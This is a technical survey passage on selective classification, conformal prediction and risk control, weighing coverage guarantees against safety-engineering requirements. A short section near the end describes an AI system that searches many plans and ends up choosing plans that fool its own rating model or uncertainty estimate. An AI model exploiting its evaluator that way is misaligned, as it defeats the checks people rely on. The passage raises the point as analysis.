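A confidence threshold is added to a network that was trained to answer everything. Geifman and El-Yaniv (2019) argue in *SelectiveNet* that a network that will answer only some inputs should be trained for those inputs. They compare this to studying for an exam on which students may choose five of ten questions. A student who studies the five easiest topics will probably do better than one who studies all ten.

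SelectiveNet is a network with three outputs, called heads, that share most of their layers. One head predicts the label and another decides whether to answer. The third head predicts labels for all the training inputs, and is used only in training, to keep the shared layers from specialising too early on the easy cases. For a target answer rate c, training minimises

½ × [selective risk + 32 × max(0, c − answer rate)²] + ½ × [average loss of the third head].

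The squared term penalises the network for answering less often than the target. The trained network does not match the target exactly, and one version with a target of 70% answered 77% of the test images. A threshold set on unlabelled images corrects this.

On CIFAR-10, SelectiveNet made fewer errors than a softmax threshold at the same answer rate. When both systems answered 90% of the images, SelectiveNet's error rate was 2.4% and the threshold's was 2.9%. When they answered 70%, the rates were 0.32% and 0.42%.

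Another approach trains a separate function, called a rejector, to decide when to abstain. Mao, Mohri and Zhong (2023), in *Predictor-Rejector Multi-Class Abstention*, assign a loss of 1 to a wrong answer, 0 to a right one, and c(x) to abstaining on input x. Minimising this loss directly is intractable for most models, so they train with smoother substitutes and prove that doing well on a substitute means doing well on the original loss. The rejector can be trained together with the predictor or added to a finished one. In their experiments on three image datasets, adding the rejector afterwards consistently outperformed methods that treat abstention as an extra class.

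Mao and colleagues give a reason to expect an advantage over confidence thresholds as well. A threshold on the predictor's own score can be suboptimal when the predictor is not the best possible classifier, which is nearly always the case.

### How the methods compare

The reported gains look less secure in a larger comparison. In *Deep Neural Network Benchmarks for Selective Classification*, Pugnana and colleagues tested 18 methods on 20 image datasets and 24 tabular ones. For each dataset, they used the same type of network with every method and tuned each method's settings. They then set thresholds for seven answer rates between 70% and 99% and measured the error on 100 resampled versions of each test set.

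An ensemble of networks, with their softmax outputs averaged, always ranked first, but 8 to 14 methods were statistically indistinguishable at the top, depending on the answer rate and type of task. The plain softmax threshold had the second-lowest average error, while SelectiveNet was significantly worse than the leaders in at least one comparison. The ensemble also takes a lot of compute because it requires training ten networks.

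The benchmark includes two methods from Franc and colleagues that learn to predict the classifier's loss, an approach that would extend naturally to cases where some errors are worse than others. Franc and colleagues reported that one of these methods consistently beat common baselines, but in the benchmark the two were the worst methods on tasks with more than two classes. Both train the classifier on only half of the training data, which may explain part of the difference.

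Pugnana and colleagues also found that, on seven datasets with a rare class, most methods abstained disproportionately on that class. At a 70% answer rate, the rare class's share of the answered cases was less than half its share of the data for 11 of the 18 methods. If the rare class is a disease, such a system abstains more often on people who have it than on healthy people. *Towards Provably Fair Machine Learning* (2026) points out that models that use confidence thresholds also tend to abstain most often on the smallest subgroups of people.

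The benchmark also applied Geifman and El-Yaniv's algorithm to 16 of the methods. Error rates stayed well below the lenient limits. The strictest limit was a tenth of the error rate from always guessing the most common class. Under that limit, the best methods averaged about a third of the permitted error, while the worst averaged about three times the permitted error. This need not contradict the theorem, because the algorithm may have returned a bound above the requested limit. Still, the algorithm was least dependable at the low error rates that safety applications tend to need.

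Rabanser and Papernot examined why real systems fall short of a perfect selection rule. They show that five sources of error together limit the size of the gap:

- noise in the labels, which no model can remove
- a model too weak to learn the best available rule
- a confidence measure that ranks inputs in the wrong order
- chance variation in a limited sample
- imperfect training and distribution shift

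Better calibration often does little to improve the ranking. In tests with three networks on CIFAR-100, temperature scaling, a common way of correcting overconfident softmax outputs, made the confidence values more accurate but left the gap almost unchanged. Ensembles of five networks reduced the gap the most, because averaging can change the order of the inputs. Rabanser and Papernot also suggest checking whether a second model can predict the classifier's mistakes better than the classifier's own confidence does. If it can, the ranking can still improve.

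### When some errors are worse than others

Ranking inputs by the chance of an error is not the same as ranking them by expected harm. Take a made-up patient whose scan shows a 3% probability of cancer. Suppose that a missed cancer costs 100, a false alarm costs 1, and a referral to a specialist costs 0.5. The expected costs are:

- answering "benign": 0.03 × 100 = 3
- answering "cancer": 0.97 × 1 = 0.97
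- referring the patient: 0.5

Referral has the lowest expected loss. But a system that treats all errors alike and answers whenever its confidence is at least 95% would answer "benign", because its confidence in that answer is 97%. For 1,000 such patients, it would miss 30 cancers, for a total loss of 3,000, compared with 500 for referring all of them. Its selective risk would still be 3%, which is within a 5% limit.

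The two policies differ over a wide range of probabilities:

| Probability of cancer | Equal error costs, 0.95 threshold | Stated costs |
|---|---|---|
| Below 0.5% | benign | benign |
| 0.5% to 5% | benign | refer |
| 5% to 50% | refer | refer |
| 50% to 95% | refer | cancer |
| Above 95% | cancer | cancer |

Given the stated penalties, fixing this requires a different threshold for each answer. A single threshold of 99.5% would stop the system from clearing patients too readily, but the system would also refer nearly everyone with a high probability of cancer.

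The theory of abstention has allowed outcomes to be weighted unequally from the beginning. Chow (1957) assigned separate weights to different types of error, to rejection and to correct recognition. The optimal strategy that Franc and colleagues describe works for any loss, including the one in this example. *Leveraging Uncertainty in Deep Learning for Selective Classification* (2019) goes further in practice by allowing separate penalties for false negatives, false positives and rejections, which can vary from case to case, as they do in fraud detection.

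Most of the prominent work on neural networks counts all errors equally, including Geifman and El-Yaniv's guarantee, the SelectiveNet image experiments and the main results of the benchmark. Mao and colleagues let the penalty for abstaining vary by input, but every wrong answer still carries a penalty of 1. A user could lower the abstention penalty for dangerous inputs, but in the cancer example the danger depends on the true diagnosis, which the system does not know. Rabanser and Papernot acknowledge that their analysis would need to be generalised to cover high-stakes decisions, where some errors are commonly worse than others.

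Applying real costs directly also requires the model's probabilities to be accurate, whereas for a fixed risk limit only the order of the confidence values matters. In the cancer example, accuracy is especially important near 0.5%, where a small absolute error can change the decision. The referral cost of 0.5 has to account for any mistakes the specialist makes.

### Combining abstention with prediction sets

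A model can use a conformal prediction set to decide when to abstain, answering if the set contains one label and otherwise passing the case on. This rule is easy to apply, but the error level α does not limit the error rate among the cases the model answers.

Suppose α is 10% and half of 1,000 inputs get a one-label set. Marginal coverage allows about 100 of the 1,000 sets to miss the true label, and all 100 misses could be among the 500 one-label sets. Up to 20% of the answers could then be wrong. In general,

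selective risk ≤ α / (share of inputs with one-label sets).

If only a fifth of inputs get one-label sets, the limit rises to 50%. With two classes, this worst case is normal, because a set with both labels cannot miss. All the misses are therefore in one-label sets, unless some sets are empty.

The remedy is to control the error rate among answered cases directly, as Geifman and El-Yaniv's algorithm does. *Conformal Risk Control for Non-Monotonic Losses* (2026) does this with conformal methods, by choosing a confidence threshold such that

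P(answered and wrong) ≤ α × P(answered).

A stricter threshold can raise the error rate among the remaining answers, which would violate standard conformal risk control's assumption that the loss never rises as the system becomes more cautious. The paper addresses this problem by proving that the choice of threshold is stable, which roughly means that no single calibration case affects it much.

*Selective Conformal Risk Control*, which Xu, Guo and Wei published in December 2025, combines abstention with prediction sets. The user sets a minimum answer rate and a limit on the average loss among accepted inputs. A confidence threshold determines which inputs the system accepts, and a second threshold determines the size of their prediction sets.

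A model cannot simply choose which cases to answer and then apply conformal prediction with ordinary calibration. If the acceptance threshold comes from the calibration cases alone, it depends on the accepted calibration cases but not on the accepted new case. These cases are then no longer exchangeable, so the usual proof of coverage fails.

SCRC-T, one of two solutions from Xu and colleagues, includes the new input when it sets the acceptance threshold, which is possible because this step needs no labels. All n+1 inputs then have the same role, and the accepted ones remain exchangeable. The guarantee is exact on average, but the system has to recalculate its thresholds for every new input.

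SCRC-I calculates the thresholds once and reuses them. It estimates a cautious lower bound on the answer rate and uses it to tighten the loss limit. If α is 10% and the lower bound is 50%, the loss from accepted inputs can be at most 5% when averaged over all inputs, or 10% when averaged over the accepted half. The one-label rule lacks this correction. The paper states that the limit holds with probability at least 1−δ over the calibration sample. However, its proof relies on conformal risk control, which limits the average loss over possible calibration sets, and the proof does not show how this limit carries over to a single set.

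In the experiments, both versions met their targets on CIFAR-10 and on a collection of more than 35,000 retinal images graded from 0 to 4 for diabetic eye disease. Accepted inputs had much smaller prediction sets than rejected ones, but those sets did not always narrow the answer to one label. With a 10% limit, SCRC-I's sets contained an average of about 2.5 of the ten CIFAR-10 labels and about 2.6 of the five disease grades.

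For the retinal images, Xu and colleagues used a weighted loss designed for ordered grades, so some mistakes on accepted images can count more than others. They give no clinical basis for the weights. The acceptance step uses only confidence measures from the classifier's outputs, such as the largest softmax output or the difference between the top two. It would therefore readily accept the patient with a 3% probability of cancer.

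## The case that coverage is not safety

Conformal prediction and selective classification start with a trained model and a chosen error level, whereas safety engineers first consider the harm a whole system could do in its surroundings and use that to work out how often each part may fail. Sceptics argue that a coverage guarantee can be obtained without most of this analysis, so a system can meet the guarantee and still be dangerous.

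### What safety engineers ask for

Bloomfield and Rushby (2024), in *Where AI Assurance Might Go Wrong*, describe how engineers establish the safety of critical systems such as aircraft flight controls. In simplified form, the process has eight steps:

1. Describe the environment, including the weather, the people involved, and the sensors and how they fail.
2. State what the system must do in that environment.
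3. Identify the hazards, such as an autopilot that pitches the nose down without a command.
4. Set safety requirements, including an acceptable rate for each kind of failure.
5. Check that the requirements deal with every hazard, and repeat the analysis when the design creates new ones.
6. Specify how the system will work.
7. Build the system and verify that it meets the specification and the safety requirements.
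8. Write an assurance case, a structured argument with evidence that the whole system is safe enough to use.

A conformal guarantee could serve as evidence in step 7. But Bloomfield and Rushby say that no accident involving a modern aircraft has come from a failure in that step. They trace such accidents to step 5, and often from there to earlier steps. In the Boeing 737 MAX crashes, for example, the designers had not dealt with the danger of a fault in a single sensor. A guarantee about a component's average error rate does not help engineers find a hazard they have overlooked.

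Machine learning makes step 7 difficult too, because nobody understands in detail how a large trained model works. Conformal prediction has an advantage here because it doesn't need that understanding. But Bloomfield and Rushby say that methods that treat the model as a black box, such as random testing, provide very little confidence. They prefer to surround the model with guards, simpler components that engineers can verify thoroughly and that check the model's behaviour as it runs.

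Bloomfield and Rushby stress that safety is a property of a system in a particular setting. The US aviation regulator certifies aeroplanes, engines and propellers, but not software on its own. How much risk to accept is a social and political decision that varies between technologies. Bloomfield and Rushby report a judgement that deaths caused by autonomous vehicles are 100 times less tolerable than deaths caused by human drivers. The 5% and 10% error levels customary in conformal prediction do not come from any such decision.

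### Failure rates and error levels

Engineers often express the required reliability of a safety function, such as an emergency shutdown, as one of the four safety integrity levels (SILs) defined in the international standard IEC 61508. The standard limits the probability of failure when needed for functions that have to act no more than about once a year, and the number of dangerous failures per hour for functions that act more often or run continuously.

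| Level | Probability of failure when needed | Dangerous failures per hour |
|---|---|---|
| SIL 1 | 1 in 100 to 1 in 10 | 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁵ |
| SIL 2 | 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100 | 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁶ |
| SIL 3 | 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 1,000 | 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻⁷ |
| SIL 4 | 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 10,000 | 10⁻⁹ to 10⁻⁸ |

A low failure rate is not enough to earn a level, because the standard also has rules for developing the hardware and software, and these get stricter as the level rises.

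The last column is the relevant one for most machine-learning systems, because they make predictions far more than once a year. In the middle column, an α of 10% would seem to match the upper limit of SIL 1, and 5% would seem to fall inside the SIL 1 range. A hypothetical driving system that makes ten predictions a second makes 36,000 an hour. With α at 10%, about 3,600 of its prediction sets would miss the truth every hour. If only one miss in a million caused a dangerous failure, the rate would be 0.0036 per hour, which is 360 times the upper limit for SIL 1. Errors in successive video frames tend to occur together, so there would be fewer separate incidents. But an engineer cannot calculate a failure rate from α without knowing which misses are dangerous.

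Lowering α is a difficult solution because a threshold for α = 10⁻⁵ needs at least 99,999 calibration cases, by the formula given earlier. Bloomfield and Rushby argue more generally that critical systems need different development methods, and that trying harder with everyday methods will not reach the required reliability.

A percentage can also mean different things in the two fields. An assurance case contains one judgement about how often the system will fail and another about how much to trust that estimate. Assessors might be 95% confident that an aircraft system will fail dangerously less than once in a billion hours. A conformal method with 95% coverage can miss the true answer one time in 20. Geifman and El-Yaniv's algorithm does separate the failure rate from the confidence in it, using a risk limit r\* and a failure probability δ. But δ accounts only for an unlucky sample, while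 assessors must also consider overlooked hazards and false assumptions.

Supporters could reply that a monitor that misses 10% of dangerous situations is still useful when combined with other safeguards. This is a reasonable use of a conformal method, but it requires a limit on the missed-alarm rate, which marginal coverage does not provide. The combined failure rate also depends on whether the safeguards tend to fail together, and Bloomfield and Rushby warn that engineers can't simply assume the failures are independent.

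### Risk as harm times probability

The National Academies' report *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025) defines risk as the product of harm and probability. It proposes that test data for safety-critical systems be divided into scenarios, each with a measure of how severe the harm could be. Developers would then have to keep risk below a set tolerance across a range of possible mixes of scenarios. Few public datasets of this kind exist.

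A made-up example shows how far coverage and risk can diverge. Suppose a car meets 990 routine scenes and 10 with a pedestrian in the road. A miss does 1 unit of harm in a routine scene and 1,000 units when there is a pedestrian. Two perception systems each miss the truth in 100 of the 1,000 scenes:

| | Routine scenes missed | Pedestrian scenes missed | Coverage | Average harm per scene |
|---|---|---|---|---|
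| System A | 100 | 0 | 90% | 0.1 |
| System B | 90 | 10 | 90% | 10.09 |

System B carries about 100 times the risk of system A, and their coverage is identical.

The National Academies report presents prediction sets as one of the more sophisticated ways to represent uncertainty. But it says that developers must calibrate these representations to the conditions a system meets after deployment, whereas a conventional calibration set comes from data collected earlier. The report adds that the data distribution inevitably changes in real applications. New labels sometimes arrive quickly enough to help keep the calibration up to date. A self-driving car could use where other road users went, which it can detect within seconds, but a hospital may wait much longer to confirm a diagnosis.

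Two of the research gaps identified in the report directly concern uncertainty. Engineers lack a general method for representing uncertainty about complex predictions, such as the position, shape and volume of a tumour, or the future paths of all the road users around a car. They also lack one for calibrating these representations, and currently improvise for each problem. Conformal prediction partly addresses the second gap because it works with any nonconformity score, but someone still has to design a score that gives useful prediction sets for a tumour or a traffic scene.

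### Recht's objections and the replies

Ben Recht, a machine-learning researcher at the University of California, Berkeley, criticised conformal prediction in a series of blog posts in 2024. Jessica Hullman, a computer scientist who studies how people use information about uncertainty, summarised his main arguments and replied to them in *When do we expect conformal prediction sets to be helpful?* She accepts most of the limitations but not the conclusion Recht draws from them.

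One of Recht's complaints is that the guarantee applies to coverage, not the width of the intervals. Even two data points are enough for 95% coverage, but with split conformal prediction, the resulting set would contain every possible answer.

A more serious objection is that a marginal guarantee reveals little about the case at hand. A doctor wants to know how likely the prediction set is to be right for this patient, not how often such sets are right on average. Angelopoulos and colleagues, leading researchers in the field, acknowledge in their textbook that marginal coverage does not rule out an unlucky batch of data that causes misses on nearly all future cases, or a group of people whose coverage is consistently too low.

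*The limits of distribution-free conditional predictive inference* (Barber, Candès and colleagues, 2019) explains that exact coverage for every individual input is impossible without assumptions about the data. Hullman replies that weaker versions are possible, such as a separate guarantee for each class, and thinks Recht overlooks them. *Conformal Prediction with Conditional Guarantees* (Gibbs, Cherian and Candès, 2023) developed a range of guarantees between marginal coverage and coverage for every individual input.

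In a later post, *Loving, hating, and sometimes misinterpreting conformal prediction for medical decisions*, Hullman criticises enthusiasts who wrongly claim that the method gives each patient a personalised measure of uncertainty. Hullman also criticises sceptics who dismiss every conformal method because of the limits of the simplest one, but points out that extensions of the simplest method need extra knowledge. For coverage to hold when conditions change, for example, the user has to specify which kinds of change to guard against.

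John Cherian, a statistician and one of the authors of the paper on conditional guarantees, took up the problem of unlucky calibration sets. Cherian, in *What is conformal prediction and why should we care about it?*, compares the conformal threshold with one that leaves out the n+1 correction. With 100 calibration cases and a 90% target, the correction raises average coverage by about 1 percentage point. But the coverage of any one system varies around the average with a standard deviation of roughly

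√(α(1−α)/n) = √(0.1 × 0.9/100) = 0.03, or 3 percentage points.

Random variation in the calibration sample therefore matters about three times as much as the correction that makes the guarantee exact. With 10,000 cases, the spread falls to 0.3 points and the correction to about 0.01 points, so the variation matters about 30 times as much. Cherian concludes that the method's real value comes from a good nonconformity score and from keeping the calibration data separate. He thus defends conformal prediction as a practical tool while conceding that its best-known feature, the exact guarantee, often adds little. The correction matters most when α is strict and the calibration set is small, which is common in safety applications. Cherian left the question of coverage for a particular person to a later post.

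Recht also argues that decisions change the data. Suppose a hospital uses a model to predict which patients will deteriorate, and treats those patients early. Many of them will then recover, so the new cases no longer resemble the calibration cases. Exchangeability fails because people acted on the predictions. *Conformal Validity Guarantees Exist for Any Data Distribution* (2024) offers a partial answer for systems that choose which data to collect next. Its methods kept coverage in experiments, and the intervals stayed informative when the researchers limited how far the system's choices could shift the data. The paper describes a basic dilemma in using statistics for control, because control changes the world and statistical methods assume it stays the same.

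Recht's remaining argument is that a doctor who can revise a treatment as the patient responds may be able to make nearly optimal decisions from an ordinary prediction, whether or not an interval around it would have contained the true outcome. In Recht's words, "What matters is whether you can do something when your predictions are wrong." Hullman answers that a prediction set could still help, for instance by listing a diagnosis that a hurried doctor had not considered. In a comment on Hullman's post, the statistician Andrew Gelman accepts Recht's argument for a series of low-stakes decisions, but not for a single large decision with little chance to adapt.

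Safety engineering supports both positions to some extent. Much like Recht, Bloomfield and Rushby want designers to plan for recovery as well as for preventing errors. But they note that some losses, such as the leak of a secret, are permanent. A reliable warning is more valuable in these cases because the system has to avoid mistakes that can't be undone.

Recht continued the argument in 2026 while teaching a course on forecasting. *Unimaginative Uncertainty* (Recht, 2026) calls prediction intervals a narrow idea of uncertainty, because most of what forecasters don't know cannot be put into numbers. Recht thinks people want a plan for recovering when the forecast fails. *Beyond the Forecast* (Recht, 2026) adds that intervals are only past quantiles used as estimates of future ones. These posts mostly concern economics, elections and other public forecasts, where conditions change and few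 comparable cases exist. Conformal assumptions fit a factory camera that inspects thousands of similar parts a day much better. Recht also grants that estimates of earthquake frequency and risk are useful for building policy, even though nobody can predict when an earthquake will happen, so average rates can help people prepare for harm.

### When there are no true labels

A more basic problem for AI alignment, the effort to make AI systems do what people want, is that conformal prediction needs a calibration set with true answers. Researchers can confirm whether a biopsy contained cancer, but they have no comparable record of how good an outcome is by human values. They can collect people's ratings and calibrate a model to predict them, but the guarantee would then cover what the raters say, including any mistakes they share.

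Even with perfect labels, an error rate measured on calibration data can mislead when an AI system searches for high-scoring outputs. Suppose a model rates possible plans, and one plan in 1,000 is bad but seriously overrated. A plan picked at random is unlikely to be one of these. But if the system generates 10,000 plans and chooses the highest-rated, about ten will be bad plans with inflated ratings, and one of them may well be chosen. The chosen plan is not exchangeable with randomly drawn calibration plans, so their error rate does not apply to it.

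An uncertainty estimate based on the same output may miss the mistake, because the search can favour plans that look both good and certain. Other uncertainty estimates are also vulnerable when a system optimises against them, so the problem is not specific to conformal prediction. Its severity depends on how hard the system searches and whether developers can calibrate on the plans it selects.

### Where the two sides disagree on facts

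Several of these disputes depend on questions that evidence can help to answer:

- whether coverage holds up in the groups and situations where a miss does the most harm
- how far a single deployed system strays from its target, especially at strict error levels
- whether coverage lasts when conditions change, including changes caused by the system's own decisions
- whether people can measure harm well enough to put a limit on it instead of on errors
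- whether people make better decisions with prediction sets than with a simple list of likely answers
- how often someone can notice and correct a mistake before it does lasting damage

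## The case for bounding harm instead of error

Coverage counts every miss as one error, but the calibration step can also use other measures of loss. Risk control, which the railway study used for some of its guarantees, limits the average loss over future cases, where the loss might be the share of a tumour that an AI system failed to mark. Several of the statisticians behind modern conformal prediction have used this approach, keeping the held-out data and the adjustable threshold but changing the quantity that the guarantee limits.

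Their methods tune a setting λ (lambda) that controls how cautious the system is. Raising λ adds labels to a prediction set, or pixels to the area marked as tumour. The aim is usually to find the least cautious λ that keeps the risk below a limit α. This limit is now in the units of the loss, so it need not be a percentage.

### Risk-controlling prediction sets

Bates, Angelopoulos and colleagues (2021), in *Distribution-Free, Risk-Controlling Prediction Sets*, imagine a classifier that sorts MRI scans into diagnoses. Missing a stroke costs 100, and missing a normal result costs 0.1. Their method returns sets of diagnoses whose average cost stays below α:

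1. For each λ, compute the average loss on the calibration set, written R̂(λ).
2. Add a margin to get an upper bound that the true risk exceeds with probability at most δ.
3. Take the smallest λ for which the bound is below α, both there and at every more cautious setting.

The risk of the calibrated system is at most α with probability at least 1−δ over the draw of the calibration set. Geifman and El-Yaniv's algorithm gives the same kind of guarantee for the error rate among a classifier's answers.

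Because the method requires a loss that never rises as the prediction sets grow, it needs no correction for trying many thresholds. The true risk falls as λ increases, so the method can accept a λ whose true risk exceeds α only if the bound is wrong at the point where the true risk crosses α.

For losses between 0 and 1, the simplest margin is √(ln(1/δ)/(2n)), from Hoeffding's inequality. With 1,000 calibration cases and δ = 0.1, the margin is 0.034, so a limit of 0.1 requires an average calibration loss below 0.066. Bates and colleagues recommend a tighter bound that adapts to how much the losses vary. Their rule of thumb is about 1,000 calibration cases for a limit of 0.1, a few thousand for 0.01 and about 10,000 for 0.001.

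The harm of missing each label can also determine which labels enter a set. The first X-ray in the earlier example had softmax outputs of 0.91 for normal, 0.06 for pneumonia and 0.03 for tuberculosis. Suppose the harms of missing these labels are 1, 5 and 20. Multiplying each output by its harm gives 0.91, 0.30 and 0.60, so a threshold of 0.5 includes tuberculosis but not pneumonia, although pneumonia is twice as likely. Bates and colleagues prove that ranking labels by this product gives the smallest average sets for a given risk, provided the probabilities are correct.

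In their main test of unequal costs, they gave each of ImageNet's 1,000 classes a random cost between 0 and 1 and chose labels by probability alone. The method held the average cost to its limit of 0.1. This confirms that the calibration works with unequal costs, but it provides no evidence about whether anyone can find the right costs.

### Learn then Test

Some measures of harm do not fall steadily as caution increases. If the loss includes unnecessary biopsies as well as missed tumours, marking more pixels lowers the total at first and then raises it. *Learn then Test* (Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues, 2021) handles such losses by choosing λ through a series of hypothesis tests.

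The user lists candidate settings. For each one, the method tests the hypothesis that the risk is above α. It calculates a p-value, which is small when the calibration losses are too low for that hypothesis to be plausible. If the p-value is small enough, the method rejects the hypothesis and certifies that the setting's risk is at most α.

Like Geifman and El-Yaniv's algorithm, the method has to correct for testing many settings. The Bonferroni correction divides δ by the number of tests, so with 1,001 settings and δ = 0.1, a setting passes only if its p-value is about 0.0001 or lower. Fixed-sequence testing is less strict because it tests each setting at the full level δ. The user ranks the settings before looking at the calibration data, usually from most to least cautious, then tests them in that order and stops at the first failure.

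With probability at least 1−δ, every certified setting meets the limit. The user can therefore choose among them by any other criterion, such as the fewest false alarms, without weakening the guarantee. If no setting passes, the method returns nothing.

Learn then Test can also enforce several limits at once, by judging each setting by its largest p-value. In one experiment, Angelopoulos and colleagues built a CIFAR-10 classifier that could reject unfamiliar images. They limited the share of ordinary images wrongly rejected to 5% and, among the ordinary images accepted, the share whose prediction sets missed the true label to 1%. The system met both limits at the guaranteed confidence level and rejected more than 99% of images from ImageNet. But neither limit covers unfamiliar images that the system accepts, so the method does not guarantee the 99% rejection rate, which was observed on only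 one collection.

The main demonstration was an object detector that had to find at least half of the objects on average, outline them with at least 50% overlap, and include the right class in at least 75% of its prediction sets. These requirements are far too loose for a self-driving car.

### Conformal risk control

Conformal risk control needs a smaller margin because it makes a weaker promise. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2022), in *Conformal Risk Control*, choose the least cautious λ that satisfies

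(n/(n+1)) · R̂(λ) + B/(n+1) ≤ α,

where B is a ceiling on the loss that any single case can incur. If no λ satisfies this, the system uses its most cautious setting. The expected loss on a new case is then at most α.

To see why, suppose we knew the new case's loss at every setting, and let λ′ be the least cautious setting at which the average loss over all n+1 cases is at most α. λ′ does not depend on the order of the cases, so if they are exchangeable, the new case is equally likely to have any of the n+1 losses at λ′. Its expected loss at λ′ is therefore their average, which is at most α.

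The new loss is unknown in practice, so the rule uses its worst possible value, B. The chosen setting is therefore at least as cautious as λ′. Because the loss never increases as the setting becomes more cautious, the expected loss stays at or below α.

If the loss is 1 for a miss and 0 otherwise, B is 1 and the rule gives the same threshold as split conformal prediction. With 1,000 calibration cases and a limit of 0.1, the rule allows an average calibration loss of up to 0.099, compared with 0.066 under the simple Hoeffding margin.

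| Method | Data | Loss | Guarantee |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk-controlling prediction sets | Independent draws from one distribution | Never rises with caution | Risk at most α, with probability at least 1−δ over calibration sets |
| Learn then Test | Independent draws from one distribution | Any loss with a valid test; several at once | All certified settings meet the limit, with probability at least 1−δ |
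| Conformal risk control | Exchangeable cases | Never rises with caution; at most B | Expected loss at most α, averaged over calibration sets |

The guarantee can fail if the loss is not monotone in λ. Angelopoulos and colleagues construct a loss that rises and falls with λ, for which the rule produces an expected loss arbitrarily close to B, however low the user sets α. Replacing the loss at each setting with the largest loss at that setting or any more cautious one restores the guarantee. *Conformal Risk Control under Non-Monotone Losses* (2026) compares this with smoothing only the average loss. Smoothing the average inflates the losses less, but its guarantee holds only in the limit of large samples.

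Angelopoulos and colleagues tested the rule on images of polyps, growths in the gut that can become cancerous. They used 1,000 images for calibration and 781 for testing, and limited the average share of missed polyp pixels to 10%. Over 1,000 random splits, the missed share averaged 9.87%, with a standard deviation of 1.14 percentage points, so many individual splits probably exceeded 10%, which the guarantee allows.

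### Choosing a threshold for missed tumour pixels

In a made-up example, a model gives every pixel of a scan a probability of being tumour, and the system marks the pixels above some cutoff. Lowering the cutoff makes the system more cautious. The loss is the share of the tumour's pixels that the system leaves unmarked, so B is 1. A hospital has 99 calibration scans and sets α = 0.1.

Suppose also that ten of the scans show an aggressive type of tumour, and doctors judge missing a given share of one to be five times as harmful as missing the same share of any other tumour. The weighted loss can then reach 5, so B is 5. The table shows the total loss over all 99 scans and the left side of the rule, which is (total loss + B)/100.

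| Cutoff | Total loss, equal weights | Rule, B = 1 | Total loss, weighted | Rule, B = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 16.8 | 0.178 | 24.8 | 0.298 |
| 0.3 | 9.6 | 0.106 | 14.4 | 0.194 |
| 0.2 | 7.2 | 0.082 | 10.4 | 0.154 |
| 0.1 | 4.0 | 0.050 | 5.6 | 0.106 |
| 0.05 | 1.9 | 0.029 | 2.7 | 0.077 |

With equal weights, the hospital should use a cutoff of 0.2. A cutoff of 0.3 narrowly fails, even though its average calibration loss, 9.6/99, is below 0.1. A hospital that wanted 90% confidence in its own system would need a cutoff of 0.1 if it used a risk-controlling prediction set with the sharper of two Hoeffding bounds that Bates and colleagues describe.

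With the weights, conformal risk control requires a cutoff of 0.05. At 0.1, the weighted losses average only 0.057, but the higher ceiling on the loss adds 0.05, which puts the total over the limit. This addition is needed because the next patient may have an aggressive tumour that the system misses completely.

If the weight were 20, the worst possible loss alone would contribute 20/100 = 0.2, which exceeds the tolerable average of 0.1, so the system would have to mark every pixel of every scan. When losses cannot be negative, a useful threshold requires at least B/α − 1 calibration cases, where B is the worst possible loss and α is the tolerable average. Here that minimum is 199. Multiplying all the weights and α by the same number changes nothing, so the important quantity is the ratio B/α.

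Using one ceiling B for every setting λ can be needlessly conservative, because the possible loss may be much smaller when the system is cautious. *Conformal Risk Training* (Yeh, Christianson and colleagues, 2025) lets B vary with λ. *A uniform improvement to conformal risk control via a generalization of e-closure* (2026) gives a more general way to make such rules less conservative. Neither approach helps if a complete miss remains possible at every useful setting.

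### Warning systems calibrated on unsafe episodes

Luo, Zhao and colleagues (2023), in *Sample-Efficient Safety Assurances using Conformal Prediction*, apply conformal prediction directly to the missed-alarm rate, the share of truly unsafe situations that raise no alarm. Their design starts with a simulator that predicts what will happen next if nobody intervenes. It works as follows:

1. Define when an outcome counts as unsafe, such as another car coming within a set distance.
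2. Collect past episodes and keep only those that turned out to be unsafe.
3. For each of these, record how safe the situation looked according to the simulator's prediction.
4. For a new situation, calculate the same predicted safety score and rank it among the scores of the unsafe episodes.
5. Stay silent only if the new situation looks safer than nearly all of them. Otherwise raise an alarm.

The ranking argument behind split conformal prediction applies here if new unsafe situations are exchangeable with the recorded ones. With M unsafe episodes and a tuning level ε, the missed-alarm rate is at most ε + 1/(M+1). For a target of 5% and 30 unsafe episodes, the system raises no alarm only when a situation looks safer than all 30. An unsafe situation looks safer than all 30 with probability 1/31, or about 3.2%.

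This resembles the separate calibration that Olsson and colleagues used for cancerous biopsies. Because safe episodes don't affect the threshold, developers can deliberately collect dangerous ones, and the guarantee still holds if danger becomes more or less frequent, but only as long as the kinds of danger stay the same.

The method needs slightly more than 1/ε unsafe episodes, and Luo and colleagues find that about 1.5/ε works well in practice. By their calculation, guarantees that hold with probability 1−δ need at least ln(1/δ)/(2ε²) episodes, or about 460 for ε = 0.05 and δ = 0.1. This comparison overstates the method's advantage because the calculation uses Hoeffding's inequality, which is loose for rare events. With 45 unsafe calibration episodes and a threshold strict enough to catch them all, an exact binomial calculation gives 90% confidence that the missed-alarm rate is at most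 5%, since 0.95⁴⁵ is just under 0.1.

Luo and colleagues tested a driver alert on recorded traffic from nuScenes, which has 952 scenes from Boston and Singapore, and a Lyft dataset, which has about 16,000. An existing model predicted where other road users would go, and the safety score was a distance that treated vehicles in the car's direction of travel as closer. The researchers took one trajectory from each scene to keep the cases exchangeable, and averaged the results over 100 random splits.

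With only 50 to 70 unsafe examples for calibration on nuScenes, missed alarms stayed within the theoretical limit, and false alarms occurred in well under 1% of safe situations. The Lyft results were similar. However, "unsafe" here meant being too close to another road user, not a collision. When danger is rare, most alarms can be false even if the false-alarm rate is low. If one situation in 1,000 were unsafe, and a system caught 95% of these but raised alarms in 1% of safe situations, about nine in ten of its alarms would be false.

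In the second test, a system had to warn before a robot arm failed to pick up and move an object. The data came from simulated grasps, and the safety score was a neural network's estimate of the chance of success.

| Safety score | ε | Missed-alarm rate | False-alarm rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Network's estimate | 5% | 5% | 11% |
| Network's estimate | 10% | 10% | 4% |
| Random noise | Various | Within the limit | 90–95% |

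The limit on missed alarms held even when the score was random noise, but only because the system raised an alarm nearly every time. Such a limit is therefore meaningful only alongside the false-alarm rate, just as coverage is meaningful only alongside the size of the prediction sets.

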